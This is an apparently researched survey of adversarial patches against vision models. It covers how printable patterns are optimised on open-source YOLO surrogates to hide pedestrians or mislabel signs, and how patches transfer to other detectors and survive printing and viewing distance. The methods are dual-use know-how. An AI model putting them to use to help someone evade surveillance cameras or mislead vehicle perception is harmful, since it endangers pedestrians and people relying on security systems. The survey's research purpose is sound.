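# Adversarial patches made on open-source models: optimisation, transfer and evaluation

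## What adversarial patches are and why open models stand in for the target

An adversarial patch is a printable pattern that covers a limited part of a scene and makes a computer vision model miss or misread what a camera records. Researchers create one by optimisation. They paste a trial pattern into many images, run the images through a model, and repeatedly adjust the pattern's pixels to bring the output closer to the error they want. Patches are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs built to make a trained model fail. They matter to anyone who relies on cameras to find pedestrians, read road signs or guard a building.

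Optimising a patch works best with full access to the model, which outsiders rarely have for the system they want to affect. They can instead optimise the patch on a freely available model, the surrogate, and rely on the patch to transfer, meaning that it also works against the target model.

### From pixels to boxes

A vision model receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic to produce one score for each class, such as "banana" or "toaster". The class with the highest score becomes the label for the whole picture. Training sets the model's weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic and often number in the millions.

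An object detector outputs a set of rectangles marking where objects are, each with a class and a score. Some older designs ran a classifier hundreds or thousands of times per image (*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision*, 2023). Much of the patch literature uses YOLO ("You Only Look Once") detectors, which process the image in a single pass. The second version, YOLOv2, reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser than the original and predicts five candidate boxes for each cell (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, 2019). An image 416 pixels square therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates, most of which contain only background.

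Each candidate box has a position, a width, a height, an objectness score (the model's confidence that the box contains any object) and a class score for every kind of object. *You Only Look Once* (2015), which introduced the family, multiplies the objectness score by each class probability to get a final score for that class. A box with an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" probability of 0.8 gets a final "person" score of 0.72. The software then drops every box below a confidence threshold the operator has chosen.

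Several of the surviving boxes usually surround the same object. To find duplicates, the software computes the intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes, which is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one of them shifted 20 pixels sideways, share 8,000 pixels and jointly cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) uses this number to thin out the list. Chakrabarty (2026), in *YOLO26*, gives the rule for a box b with score s, where M is the highest-scoring box and N the chosen overlap limit:

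- if IoU(M, b) < N, the score s stays as it is;
- if IoU(M, b) ≥ N, the score s becomes 0.

The procedure keeps M, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, then repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. With a limit of 0.5, it deletes the lower-scoring of the two boxes in the example.

To hide a person, a patch has to push every candidate box for that person below the threshold. If it suppresses only the strongest box, the runner-up, which NMS would otherwise have deleted, survives in its place. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ranks detectors as harder to fool than classifiers for much the same reason: the attack has to succeed in many boxes of different sizes.

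Newer detectors differ in how they score and filter boxes. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) reports that YOLOv7 still has an objectness score, whereas YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and several contemporaries have only class scores. YOLOv10 does not use NMS, and neither does YOLO26, released in January 2026, which is trained to give one box per object. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images, still use NMS. These differences are one reason a pattern that works on one detector may fail on another.

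Researchers also use IoU to score detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a human-drawn box exceeds a set value, often 0.5. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Mean average precision (mAP), the standard summary, combines recall with the share of predictions that are correct, across all confidence thresholds and classes.

### Patches, faint perturbations and the aims of an attack

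Research on adversarial examples began around 2013, when two groups independently found that gradient optimisation could produce small changes to an input that flipped a model's answer. In the usual formulation, every pixel of the image may change, but only by a small amount, so that a person sees no difference. *DetectorGuard* (2021) contrasts this with a patch, which can change pixels by any amount, but only within a restricted region.

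Patches suit physical attacks better than faint changes spread over a whole image, which normally require access to the image file. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) explains that printing such a change is not an easy substitute, because a camera may not register it and nobody can repaint a road sign's background, which shifts as the viewer moves. A patch is already in the scene when the camera takes the picture, so it appears in the image the model receives.

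A drawback of patches is that people can see them. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) responds that many systems run without a person checking each input, and that a passer-by who notices a patch may take it for art. This argument is reasonable for an unattended camera but weaker for a guarded entrance.

Attackers use patches to cause different kinds of error. *TPatch* (2024) distinguishes hiding attacks, which make a detector miss an object that is there; creating attacks, which make it report an object that isn't there; and altering attacks, which make a classifier assign an object to the wrong class. *SwitchPatch* (2025) has a similar list and adds two errors for models that estimate distance, making an obstacle appear farther away or nearer than it is. The abbreviation "AA" stands for altering in *TPatch* and appearing in *SwitchPatch*. An attack is targeted if the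 attacker picks the wrong answer in advance, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

Trying to hide an object can also make the detector misclassify it. When Thys and colleagues tried to hide people by lowering the "person" class score, the optimisation tended to push the detector towards another class. One of their patches, made by lowering objectness and class score together, came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Whether that counts as success depends on how the detections are used. An alarm that reacts only to people stays silent whether the detector misses a person or mislabels them, but a car that brakes for any obstacle might still brake if the detector reports a teddy bear.

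### Access, and the need for a surrogate

How an attacker makes a patch depends on what they know about the target. White-box access means full knowledge of the model. The weights matter most because they let the attacker compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel of the patch, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Real attackers seldom have this much information. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks anyway is to learn how well a system and its defences hold up against the worst possible adversary.

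With black-box query access, the maker can submit images and see the model's outputs but not its internals. If the outputs include confidence scores, the maker can estimate the gradient by comparing the scores of slightly different images. If the model returns only a label, the maker can still trace the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. A printed pattern that must work across many scenes would presumably need more. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) argues that extensive querying is expensive and easily raises alarms.

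Many real cameras give an attacker no score to optimise a patch against. Someone walking past a closed surveillance system or in front of a car, for example, has black-box access without queries. The patch maker therefore carries out a white-box attack on an available model, called a surrogate, and uses the resulting patch against the target. Some researchers train the surrogate on the target's outputs, which again takes queries. Others use one or more independently trained models and never query the target.

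NIST groups intermediate cases, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, as grey-box. Papers also use these labels differently. *AdvReal* (2025), a framework for making and testing patches on clothing, includes queries in its definition of black-box access. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, call their attack white-box because they optimise with a detector's gradients, yet they expect the patch to work on detectors they know nothing about. Readers have to check whether a label describes how a patch was made or how it was tested.

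"Open-source" here loosely means that anyone can download a model's trained weights and the code to run it, which is all a gradient calculation requires. The training images and full training recipe may not be public. YOLO26 is a current example, with both code and models online. Its developer, Ultralytics, describes the YOLO family as the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. Ultralytics has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is even roughly right, a surrogate from the same family will often resemble the target.

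Shared training data may make the open model and the target even more alike. The YOLOv2 model that Thys and colleagues attacked in 2019 had learned its categories from COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs, and Jocher and colleagues report YOLO26's accuracy on the same collection. Models that learn the same categories from the same pictures plausibly rely on similar visual cues. NIST cites several papers which found that the boundaries between classes in separately trained models intersect, and which link this to transfer. Thys and colleagues argue that the teddy-bear patch transfers less well to models whose training data had no teddy-bear class, though they give no measurements.

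### The early experiments

Printed attacks on vision models predate the adversarial patch in its present form. In 2016 Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition software or pass for somebody else. Each pair was designed for one wearer's face.

The following year, Eykholt and colleagues attached black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, to a real stop sign. They tested the stickers on a classifier they had trained on 17 types of American sign. It labelled the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in all the still images, taken from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the sampled frames of a video shot from a moving car. Stickers made for a second classifier succeeded in 80% of the still images and 87.5% of the frames.

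These figures depend partly on favourable test conditions. The team had full access to both classifiers and left the black-box case open. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they used a partly random crop instead, targeted success fell to an average of 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. A detector has to find the sign by itself, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which used data shared by Eykholt's team, disputed that the signs worked on detectors. Eykholt's team later reported that an improved version of their method fooled one.

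Brown and colleagues made a patch that was not tied to a particular object. They optimised a single round sticker over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, a well-known classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They argue that a classifier must give one label even to a picture of several things, so it learns to pick out the most salient item, and an optimised patch can be more salient than any real object. Their control, a plain picture of a toaster, was much less effective than the patch.

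They expected a detector to report such a patch as a toaster without changing what it detected elsewhere in the image. Thys and colleagues showed that a patch can also hide people, who vary far more in shape, clothing and pose than stop signs do. They made a square patch about 40 centimetres across for a person to hold in front of the body. When they pasted it digitally into a standard set of pedestrian photographs, YOLOv2's recall fell to 26%. A patch of random noise applied the same way left recall at 87%, so covering part of the body explains only a small part of the drop. The 100% recall on clean images slightly overstates the detector's performance, because the team used YOLOv2's own detections on those images as the correct answers. They also filmed people holding a printed copy and judged that it worked quite well, but gave no success rate.

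### Two gaps

A patch made on a surrogate and then printed has to keep working both on a different model and in physical form. Thys and colleagues acknowledged that their patches did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector that, unlike YOLO, first proposes regions and then classifies them. Seven years later, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still names limited transfer between different architectures as a main weakness of existing methods. The paper proposes a remedy and may stress the problem for that reason, but the early results also showed poor transfer.

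The other gap is between the screen and the physical scene. Printers do not reproduce every colour, the lighting varies, and cloth wrinkles. Bagley and colleagues explain that distance also weakens a patch, because neighbouring colours blend when it takes up fewer pixels, and the fine detail that carried part of its effect is lost. They add that many earlier studies measured success mainly on digital images and gave only limited, qualitative real-world evidence.

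A patch method's transfer between models is a poor guide to its success in physical trials, and vice versa. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* credits the T-SEA method with the best transfer between models from a single surrogate. In the physical trials of *AdvReal* against the detector YOLOv12, T-SEA succeeded 21.65% of the time, compared with 70.13% for AdvReal's patches. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so the exact margin deserves some caution.

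Most early experiments tested either whether a patch worked in the physical world or whether it transferred to an unfamiliar model. Eykholt and colleagues used real signs outdoors, but had full knowledge of the models they attacked. Brown and colleagues optimised a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth, but with digital images. They also ran one small test of both together, photographing a printed patch with a third-party recognition app. The patch transferred to some extent, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture. They suggested that printing might have weakened it, as they had not optimised the colours for print. Because the model and the medium had both changed, they could not tell from this test which change was responsible.

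## The loss a patch is optimised against

Researchers optimise a patch by minimising a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the error they want. If the aim is to hide people, the loss usually combines the scores that a detector gives to boxes around people, so a lower loss means weaker detections. A detector outputs hundreds or thousands of scores for each image, and published methods differ in which ones they use and how they combine them.

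### The optimisation loop

The loop starts with a patch of random pixels and a collection of photographs of people. Software pastes the patch into each photograph using a mask M, a grid the size of the image that contains 1 wherever the patch should appear and 0 everywhere else. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *MVPatch*, write this step as an equation, in which x is the photograph, p is the patch after scaling and positioning, and x_adv is the combined image:

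x_adv = x(1 − M) + pM

The multiplication is pixel by pixel. The second term is zero where M is 0, which leaves the photograph, and the first term is zero where M is 1, which leaves the patch.

The surrogate then processes the combined images. In ordinary training, software adjusts a model's weights to suit a fixed set of images. Thys and colleagues did the opposite: they froze the weights and adjusted only the patch. After computing the loss from the surrogate's scores, the software works backwards through the network's layers to get the gradient for each pixel of the combined image. Only the pixels under the mask depend on the patch, so the gradient for the patch is

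∂L/∂p = M × ∂L/∂x_adv

If the gradient for one pixel's red value is positive, more red there would raise the loss, so the optimiser makes that pixel slightly less red. It adjusts every value in the patch this way, then repeats the process with other photographs. Because the same patch is used on all of them, adjustments that lower the loss only for one person's clothes or pose tend to cancel out.

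Thys and colleagues positioned the patch using the boxes the surrogate predicted on the clean photographs, so they did not have to label people by hand. They always put the patch in the same position relative to the box. In their digital tests, the patch was not aligned with the centre of the people it failed to hide, and they attribute these failures to the fixed placement.

### Objectness, class score or both

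YOLOv2 multiplies an objectness score by a class score, so a patch can remove a box by lowering either factor. Thys and colleagues made one patch for each option and compared the detector's recall:

| What the loss minimised | Recall |
|---|---|
| Objectness | 26% |
| Objectness × "person" score | 39% |
| "Person" score | 78% |
| Nothing (random noise patch) | 87% |

The patch made with the class score alone was only nine points better than noise. The comparison covers one detector, one set of photographs and one confidence threshold, but minimising objectness became common. Bagley and colleagues minimised the highest objectness score in 2025. Other methods use the product of the objectness and class scores, including *AdvART* (2023) and *DAP* (2023), which make patches that look like ordinary pictures. *AdvART* minimises the largest product among the boxes, and *DAP* minimises the average.

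### An example with three boxes

A numerical example shows the difference between the largest value and the average. Suppose a detector produces three candidate boxes for one person and reports a box only if the product of its two scores is at least 0.5.

| Box | Objectness | "Person" score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Without a patch, A and B both pass. If they overlap heavily, NMS keeps A and deletes B, and the operator sees one box. If a patch lowers only A's objectness, to 0.3, A's product falls to 0.24 and its box disappears. B still has a product of 0.54, and NMS no longer deletes it because A is gone, so the detector still reports the person.

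If the loss is the largest product, it starts at 0.72 and its gradient comes entirely from box A. Once A's product falls below 0.54, B has the largest product and the gradient comes from B. The optimiser therefore always works on the box with the largest product, and when the loss is below 0.5, the detector reports no boxes.

The average product is 0.45, which is already below the threshold even though the person is in plain view. All three boxes contribute equally to its gradient, including C, which the detector would not have reported anyway. A worse patch can also have a lower average. For example, if one patch leaves products of 0.52, 0.10 and 0.01 and another leaves 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the averages are 0.21 and 0.33. The first patch has the lower average but leaves A above the threshold, while the second brings all three boxes below it and hides the person.

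The choice of score also affects which detection the optimiser targets first. B has the largest "person" score, so a loss based on that score alone starts with B, even though A is the stronger detection. A loss based on objectness starts with A. If the class scores stay the same, the optimiser then has to lower A's objectness below 0.625 and B's below about 0.56.

In a real detector, most candidate boxes contain only background and already score close to zero, so averaging over all of them would be nearly useless. Researchers average over a selection instead. *CDUPatch* (2025), an attack on detectors that use both visible and infrared images, averages the scores of the boxes on targets that carry the patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* averages object confidence and adds a term that compares the predicted class with a target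 label.

In *BadPatch*, Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024) explain why averaging the product can work better than taking the largest one in photographs of groups. The largest product belongs to a single person, so each step is based on that person alone. If the dataset's labels are incomplete, that person may not have a patch, and the step is wasted. They averaged the product over all boxes that overlap a labelled person by more than a set amount. In their comparison, this loss fell more steadily than the largest product and gave a strong attack earlier in training. Because they introduced the averaging and the selection by overlap together, it is unclear which one helped. Taking the largest product separately for each person with a patch might solve the same problem.

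### Detectors without an objectness score

Because many newer detectors lack an objectness score, *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, which made patches on 28 detectors, had to change the loss from one family to the next:

- For YOLOv7, the loss is the highest objectness.
- For YOLOv8, YOLOv9, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, the loss is the highest class score.
- For YOLOv10, the loss is the sum of the highest class scores from its two heads.

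YOLOv10 has two heads, the parts of the network that output boxes. One learned to give a single box per object, and the other learned to give several. If the loss covered only one head and the final boxes came from the other, the optimiser could lower scores that never affect the result. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) also uses the scores of both heads against YOLOv10.

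The poor result from minimising the class score on YOLOv2 does not carry over to these detectors. The class score is one of two factors in YOLOv2's confidence score, but it is the whole confidence score in YOLOv8, where pushing it below the threshold is enough to remove the box.

Both papers compute the loss from the scores before the sigmoid, the function that maps a raw score to the range from 0 to 1. The slope of the sigmoid is s(1 − s), where s is the resulting score, so it is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 but about 0.01 for a score of 0.99. If the loss used the scores after the sigmoid, the most confident boxes, which a patch most needs to suppress, would therefore produce the weakest gradients.

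Even with an adapted loss, the optimisation does not work equally well on every detector. Patches made on most other families harmed YOLO-NAS more than patches made on YOLO-NAS itself did, and the same was largely true of RT-DETR. A patch should normally work best on the model it was optimised on, so the optimisation most likely went badly on these two, perhaps because the loss did not suit them. A weak patch therefore does not prove that the detector it was made on is a poor surrogate.

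Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, avoid the problem by using only outputs that every detector has. They minimise the "person" confidence of the box that overlaps the person most. They tested this loss on ten detectors, including YOLO26 and two built on transformers. The loss suits detectors that give one box per object. When there are many candidates, the box that overlaps the person most may not be the most confident. If that box were C in the example above, the optimiser would lower C's confidence without targeting A or B.

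### Attacking the position of the box

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* ran a pilot experiment with a loss based only on IoU, which optimises the patch to push the predicted box away from the person instead of lowering the box's score. The overlap between the box and the person fell to about 0.6, but confidence stayed high and the attack did not succeed on any image. The paper then used a loss that multiplies IoU by the two scores.

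Position matters more when the target is a tracker, which follows people from frame to frame. *PapMOT* (2025) combines the average detection score with a term for the height and width of the box, so that a box produced by the patch can replace the person's own box.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, attack confidence, position and NMS together. They argue that if a patch disturbs only one of these, the others can compensate. The loss of their method, TriPatch, has three attack terms:

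- The confidence term is the average confidence of all "person" boxes above a minimum score.
- The position term is the IoU of each of these boxes with the real person, multiplied by the box's confidence and averaged.
- The NMS term is the average, over pairs of the most confident boxes, of φ(IoU − τ) × c₁ × c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are the two confidences, τ is the overlap limit for NMS and φ(u) = log(1 + eᵘ).

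A fourth term keeps the patch's colours and contrast within a range that suits printing.

The NMS term does not match its description. Yan and colleagues write that it makes boxes more likely to suppress each other, which happens when their overlap is above the limit. But φ grows with overlap, so minimising the term reduces the overlap, and NMS then deletes fewer boxes. If A and B in the example no longer overlapped, both would appear on the screen.

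The term may still help, because it also contains the two confidences. For two boxes with an IoU of 0.67 and a limit of 0.5, separating them completely reduces φ from 0.78 to 0.47, a cut of about 40%. Halving both confidences cuts the whole term by 75%, so in practice it may act mostly as a second confidence term.

### How well TriPatch works

Yan and colleagues tested TriPatch on two sets of photographs with eight detectors, Faster R-CNN and seven versions of YOLO. They counted each detector's output on the clean images as correct, so every detector started at an mAP of 100%. On the INRIA pedestrian photographs, patches tested on the detector they were optimised against cut its mAP to between 0.89% (YOLOv2) and 28.40% (Faster R-CNN).

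TriPatch had the lowest mAP on all eight detectors in a comparison with five earlier methods, but the margin varied. It reduced mAP to 7.42% on YOLOv8, against 12.35% for T-SEA, the next best. On YOLOv4 it reduced mAP to 18.87%, only slightly below the 19.67% for the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues. The TriPatch patches in this comparison were all tested on the surrogate they were optimised on, so the results show white-box strength, not transfer. The comparison also lacks a control patch, so it is impossible to tell how much of the drop comes from covering the person.

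The transfer results are harder to interpret because the paper's table labels the rows as the detectors under attack and the columns as the surrogates, while the text reverses these labels. By the table's labels, a patch made on YOLOv2 leaves Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 1.15%, far below the 28.40% for a patch made on Faster R-CNN itself. By the text, the YOLOv2 patch leaves it with 44.25%. The text's version is more plausible, since Thys and colleagues also found that patches made on YOLOv2 transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN. The text also describes the attacks as generally more effective on INRIA than on the more varied COCO photographs, but all eight white-box results are stronger on COCO.

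For the printed test, volunteers wore a patch at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at three angles, with 20 trials for each combination. Yan and colleagues plot the success rates in a chart and describe them as high, with the best results from the front and at 1 to 1.5 metres. Even 18 successes in 20 trials would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The researchers call 1.5 metres far range, but surveillance cameras often film people from much farther away.

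Yan and colleagues also removed the attack terms one at a time. Each removal weakened the patch, and the full method gave similar results from four random starting points. This supports using all three terms on YOLOv5 with the INRIA photographs, the only combination they tested, but it does not show that the terms work for the reasons given. All three contain confidence, so removing any of them also reduces the pressure on confidence. mAP can also fall when a patch adds extra boxes around a person who is still detected. A better check of the NMS term would keep the product of the two confidences and remove only the overlap factor. Testing TriPatch on a detector without NMS would also help, because any benefit there would have to come from something other than an effect on NMS.

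### Free pixels or ordinary-looking pictures

If every pixel can take any colour, optimisation tends to produce a harsh, busy pattern. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports that such textures are hard to print and easy to notice. Many researchers therefore restrict the patterns the optimiser can produce.

Zhou and colleagues let every pixel vary but add a penalty for differing from a chosen picture, such as a painting. A larger weight on the penalty keeps the patch closer to the picture.

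Another approach searches the outputs of an image generator, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. The optimiser leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only the code, following the gradient back through the surrogate and then through the generator. The patch stays reasonably natural because it is always an output of the generator, but the generator may be unable to produce the strongest pattern.

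Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Recent methods often use diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Wang, Ma and Jiang first find a latent code that reproduces a reference picture, then change the code within a fixed limit. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes several variants, including one that changes the code's frequency components.

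*AdvTiles* builds camouflage clothing from small tiles in a fixed set of colours. The optimiser adjusts the shapes within each tile and chooses which tile goes where. This choice is all-or-nothing and has no gradient, so the method draws the picture with the chosen tile but computes the gradient as if it blended all the tiles according to their probabilities. The clothing succeeded in 86.2% of digital tests on average. This figure is not comparable with results for a small patch, because the clothing covers both shirt and trousers.

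### What a natural look costs

Zhou and colleagues measured the trade-off between naturalness and attack strength by raising the weight on their similarity penalty in steps. Their naturalness score, which measures how closely the patch matches the chosen picture, rose from 35.59 to 81.01. Average mAP rose from 32.30% to 39.69%, so the attack became weaker. A plain grey patch left an mAP of 74.05%, so the more natural patch kept about four fifths of the drop in mAP beyond that caused by covering alone. Feedback from 20 participants suggested that patches scoring above about 75 looked more natural, with little noticeable improvement at higher scores.

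Wang, Ma and Jiang found a similar trade-off when they ran their optimisation a second time, starting from the finished patch. On YOLOv4-tiny, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 75.5% to 79.1%, while the similarity between the patch and a written description of the original picture fell from 77.6% to 69.4%. On YOLOv5s, ASR rose by 4.3 points and similarity fell by 13.2 points. A model computed this similarity, so it only roughly approximates human judgement. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used human raters, who judged its patches closer to real pictures than those of earlier methods.

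The cost is less clear when patches meet a different detector. Wang, Ma and Jiang tested several patches made on YOLOv4-tiny, with these success rates in digital images:

| Patch | YOLOv4-tiny (surrogate) | YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv12s | RT-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Ma and Jiang (diffusion) | 79.1% | 73.6% | 21.0% | 46.5% |
| *Diffusion to Confusion* (diffusion) | 75.0% | 69.1% | 26.0% | 39.7% |
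| Earlier GAN-generated patch | 78.9% | 74.2% | 22.0% | 48.3% |
| T-SEA (free pixels) | 56.8% | 59.0% | 62.1% | 32.1% |
| Unaltered reference picture | 36.9% | 38.1% | 17.4% | 27.3% |
| Plain grey | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.3% | 16.5% |

The natural-looking patches did better than T-SEA on three of these detectors and much worse on YOLOv12s, where they barely improved on the unaltered picture. A natural-looking patch that Wang, Ma and Jiang made directly on YOLOv12s succeeded 63.7% of the time, but their method failed to transfer to it from YOLOv4-tiny. T-SEA also uses techniques designed to improve transfer, so the free pixels may not explain its advantage on YOLOv12s.

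The unaltered reference picture is a useful control because it hid people more often than plain grey on all four detectors. On its surrogate, the diffusion patch by Wang, Ma and Jiang gains 49 points over grey and 42 over its own reference picture.

A natural-looking patch may not be at a disadvantage in physical tests. On digital images, the patch by Thys and colleagues reduced YOLOv2's mAP to 4.69%, while a picture-like patch by Zhou and colleagues left it at 30.26%. But when volunteers held patches against their chests at distances of up to four metres, two picture-like patches by Zhou and colleagues succeeded 22.6% and 26.3% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the patch by Thys and colleagues and 5.0% for an ordinary picture. Zhou and colleagues were testing their own method and had optimised it on five detectors at once, so the natural look may not explain the result. Another possible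 explanation is that broad shapes survive distance and a camera better than fine, harsh detail.

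## How printing, cameras and viewpoint enter the optimisation

By default, the surrogate receives the patch during optimisation in exactly the colours stored in the file. The printer, lighting, lens, sensor and image-processing software all change a printed patch before it reaches the target model. Researchers simulate some of these changes in the optimisation loop so that the gradient favours patterns that still work after them.

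### From the file to the model

A printer can produce only a limited range of colours, called its gamut, and replaces any colour outside it with the nearest one it can print. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to measure the change. On a scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible, the median error was 14.4. The printed colours were also 46% less colourful on average than those in the file. These figures are for one printer and one material. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, found that their 3D printer's colours varied even between prints.

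The light in the scene also changes the patch's colours. Under a warm lamp, the blue parts darken more than the red parts, and a shadow or reflection may fall on only half of the patch. If the patch is at an angle to the camera, it looks narrower, and its nearer edge looks longer than its farther one. If it is printed on cloth, stretches and folds shift parts of the pattern and hide others.

The lens and any movement blur the pattern, and each sensor pixel records the average light over a small area. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) then turns the sensor readings into a picture by estimating missing colour values, removing noise, correcting the white balance and adjusting the contrast. Noise removal can also smooth away fine adversarial detail. Finally, software resizes the picture to the model's input size.

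### How many pixels remain

For a patch that faces the camera, the width in the image is

w = f × L / d

where L is the real width, d is the distance and f is the focal length expressed in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 30 cm wide spans 1,000 × 0.3 / 5 = 60 pixels at 5 metres. Turning the patch sideways multiplies the width by the cosine of the angle, which is 0.5 for 60 degrees.

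| Distance | Camera image | Image resized to a third | Resized, patch turned 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 60 × 60 | 20 × 20 | 10 × 20 |
| 20 m | 15 × 15 | 5 × 5 | 2.5 × 5 |

A patch file 300 pixels square contains 90,000 pixels. At 20 metres, the model receives at most 25 pixels of the patch, each roughly the average of a 60 × 60 block in the file. If the pattern is a fine chequerboard of black and white pixels, every block averages to the same grey, and the model receives a plain grey square. The chequerboard may have lowered the surrogate's scores when the software pasted it in at a large size, but it cannot affect any model at 20 metres because the image no longer contains it.

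In this example, one pixel of the model's input covers 1.5 cm of the patch at 5 metres and 6 cm at 20 metres. Alternating stripes narrower than one pixel's coverage blend together, so only broad areas of colour can affect the model at a distance. The optimisation does not favour such areas unless it includes images in which the patch appears small.

Shrestha and colleagues build this limit into the optimisation by blurring the patch before pasting it into an image. The amount of blur depends on how much ground one image pixel covers. Blurring removes detail too fine for the image to capture, but it does not increase the number of pixels a small patch covers. Their patch is a decal for a vehicle roof, meant to fool models that analyse aerial images. In simulated overhead views, it fooled a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel, in 69.1% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up but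 in only 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. Even at around 40 metres, the altitude that matches their blur setting, it succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

### Averaging over viewing conditions

Athalye and colleagues introduced expectation over transformation (EOT), which most patch methods now use in some form. Instead of minimising the loss for one view of the patch, EOT minimises the average over many:

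minimise over p: E[L(t(p))], with t drawn from T

Here p is the patch, t is a random combination of changes (such as a rotation, a smaller size and dimmer light), T is the range of combinations and their probabilities, and L is the loss after the software applies t to the patch and pastes the result into a photograph. E is the average of L over combinations drawn from T. Nobody can compute this average over every possible combination, so each step of the optimisation draws a few new ones at random, averages their gradients and adjusts the patch.

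Suppose that changing one pixel lowers the loss by 0.03 when the patch faces the camera but raises it by 0.05 when the patch is turned. An optimiser that uses only frontal views would make the change. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the loss over views, so if both views are equally likely, it would reject the change because the average loss would rise by 0.01.

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 3D-printed objects, changing the colours over the whole surface with full access to the classifier. They randomly shifted the red, green and blue values during optimisation to allow for printing errors. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the classifier labelled a printed turtle "rifle" 82% of the time and classified it as a turtle 2% of the time. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59% of photographs and correctly in 10%. The results show that a rough simulation can be good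 enough for a real object, although a patch has much less surface to alter.

The researcher has to choose T, and, as Athalye and colleagues point out, EOT gives no guarantee for conditions outside it. A low average can also hide a condition in which the patch fails. If a person's detection score is 0.1 in four of five equally likely conditions and 0.9 in the fifth, the average is only 0.26, but the detector still finds the person in the fifth.

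### Penalties for noise and unprintable colours

In their work on eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues added two penalties to the loss that many later methods have kept. With weights α and β, the complete loss becomes

E[L(t(p))] + α × TV(p) + β × NPS(p)

Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Bagley and colleagues use this form, where i and j give a pixel's position:

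TV(p) = Σ √((p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²)

*AdvReal* adds up the absolute differences instead. In a row of ten pixels, a single jump from black (0) to white (1) gives a total of 1, and so does a gradual change from black to white. Pixels that alternate between black and white give 9. TV therefore penalises rapid alternation much more than a few sharp edges.

The TV penalty favours smoother patterns, which generally survive printing and photography better, but its formula doesn't include the viewing distance or the camera. Stripes ten file pixels wide have a fairly low TV and would still vanish at 20 metres in the example above. The penalty can also remove useful edges. Shrestha and colleagues found that the ordinary penalty erased the outlines of the design they wanted to keep, so they weakened it along those outlines.

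The non-printability score (NPS) adds up each pixel's distance to the nearest colour in a set C of printable colours:

NPS(p) = Σ min |p(i,j) − c|, with c chosen from C

A pixel whose colour is in C adds nothing to the NPS. Using NPS means assuming that C describes the printer and that the printer reproduces those colours accurately. NPS doesn't account for the lighting or the camera. According to Shrestha and colleagues, researchers typically use a generic set of colours instead of measuring their own printer.

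Shrestha and colleagues tested whether the choice of colours matters by optimising patches with either a generic set of colours or the colours they had measured, keeping all other settings identical. They repeated each optimisation three times. The measured colours clearly strengthened the patch on three of six conventional segmentation models, in one case raising success from 65.5% to 77.5%, but weakened it by one or two percentage points on two of four detectors. Realistic colours therefore do not necessarily weaken a patch, at least in simulation.

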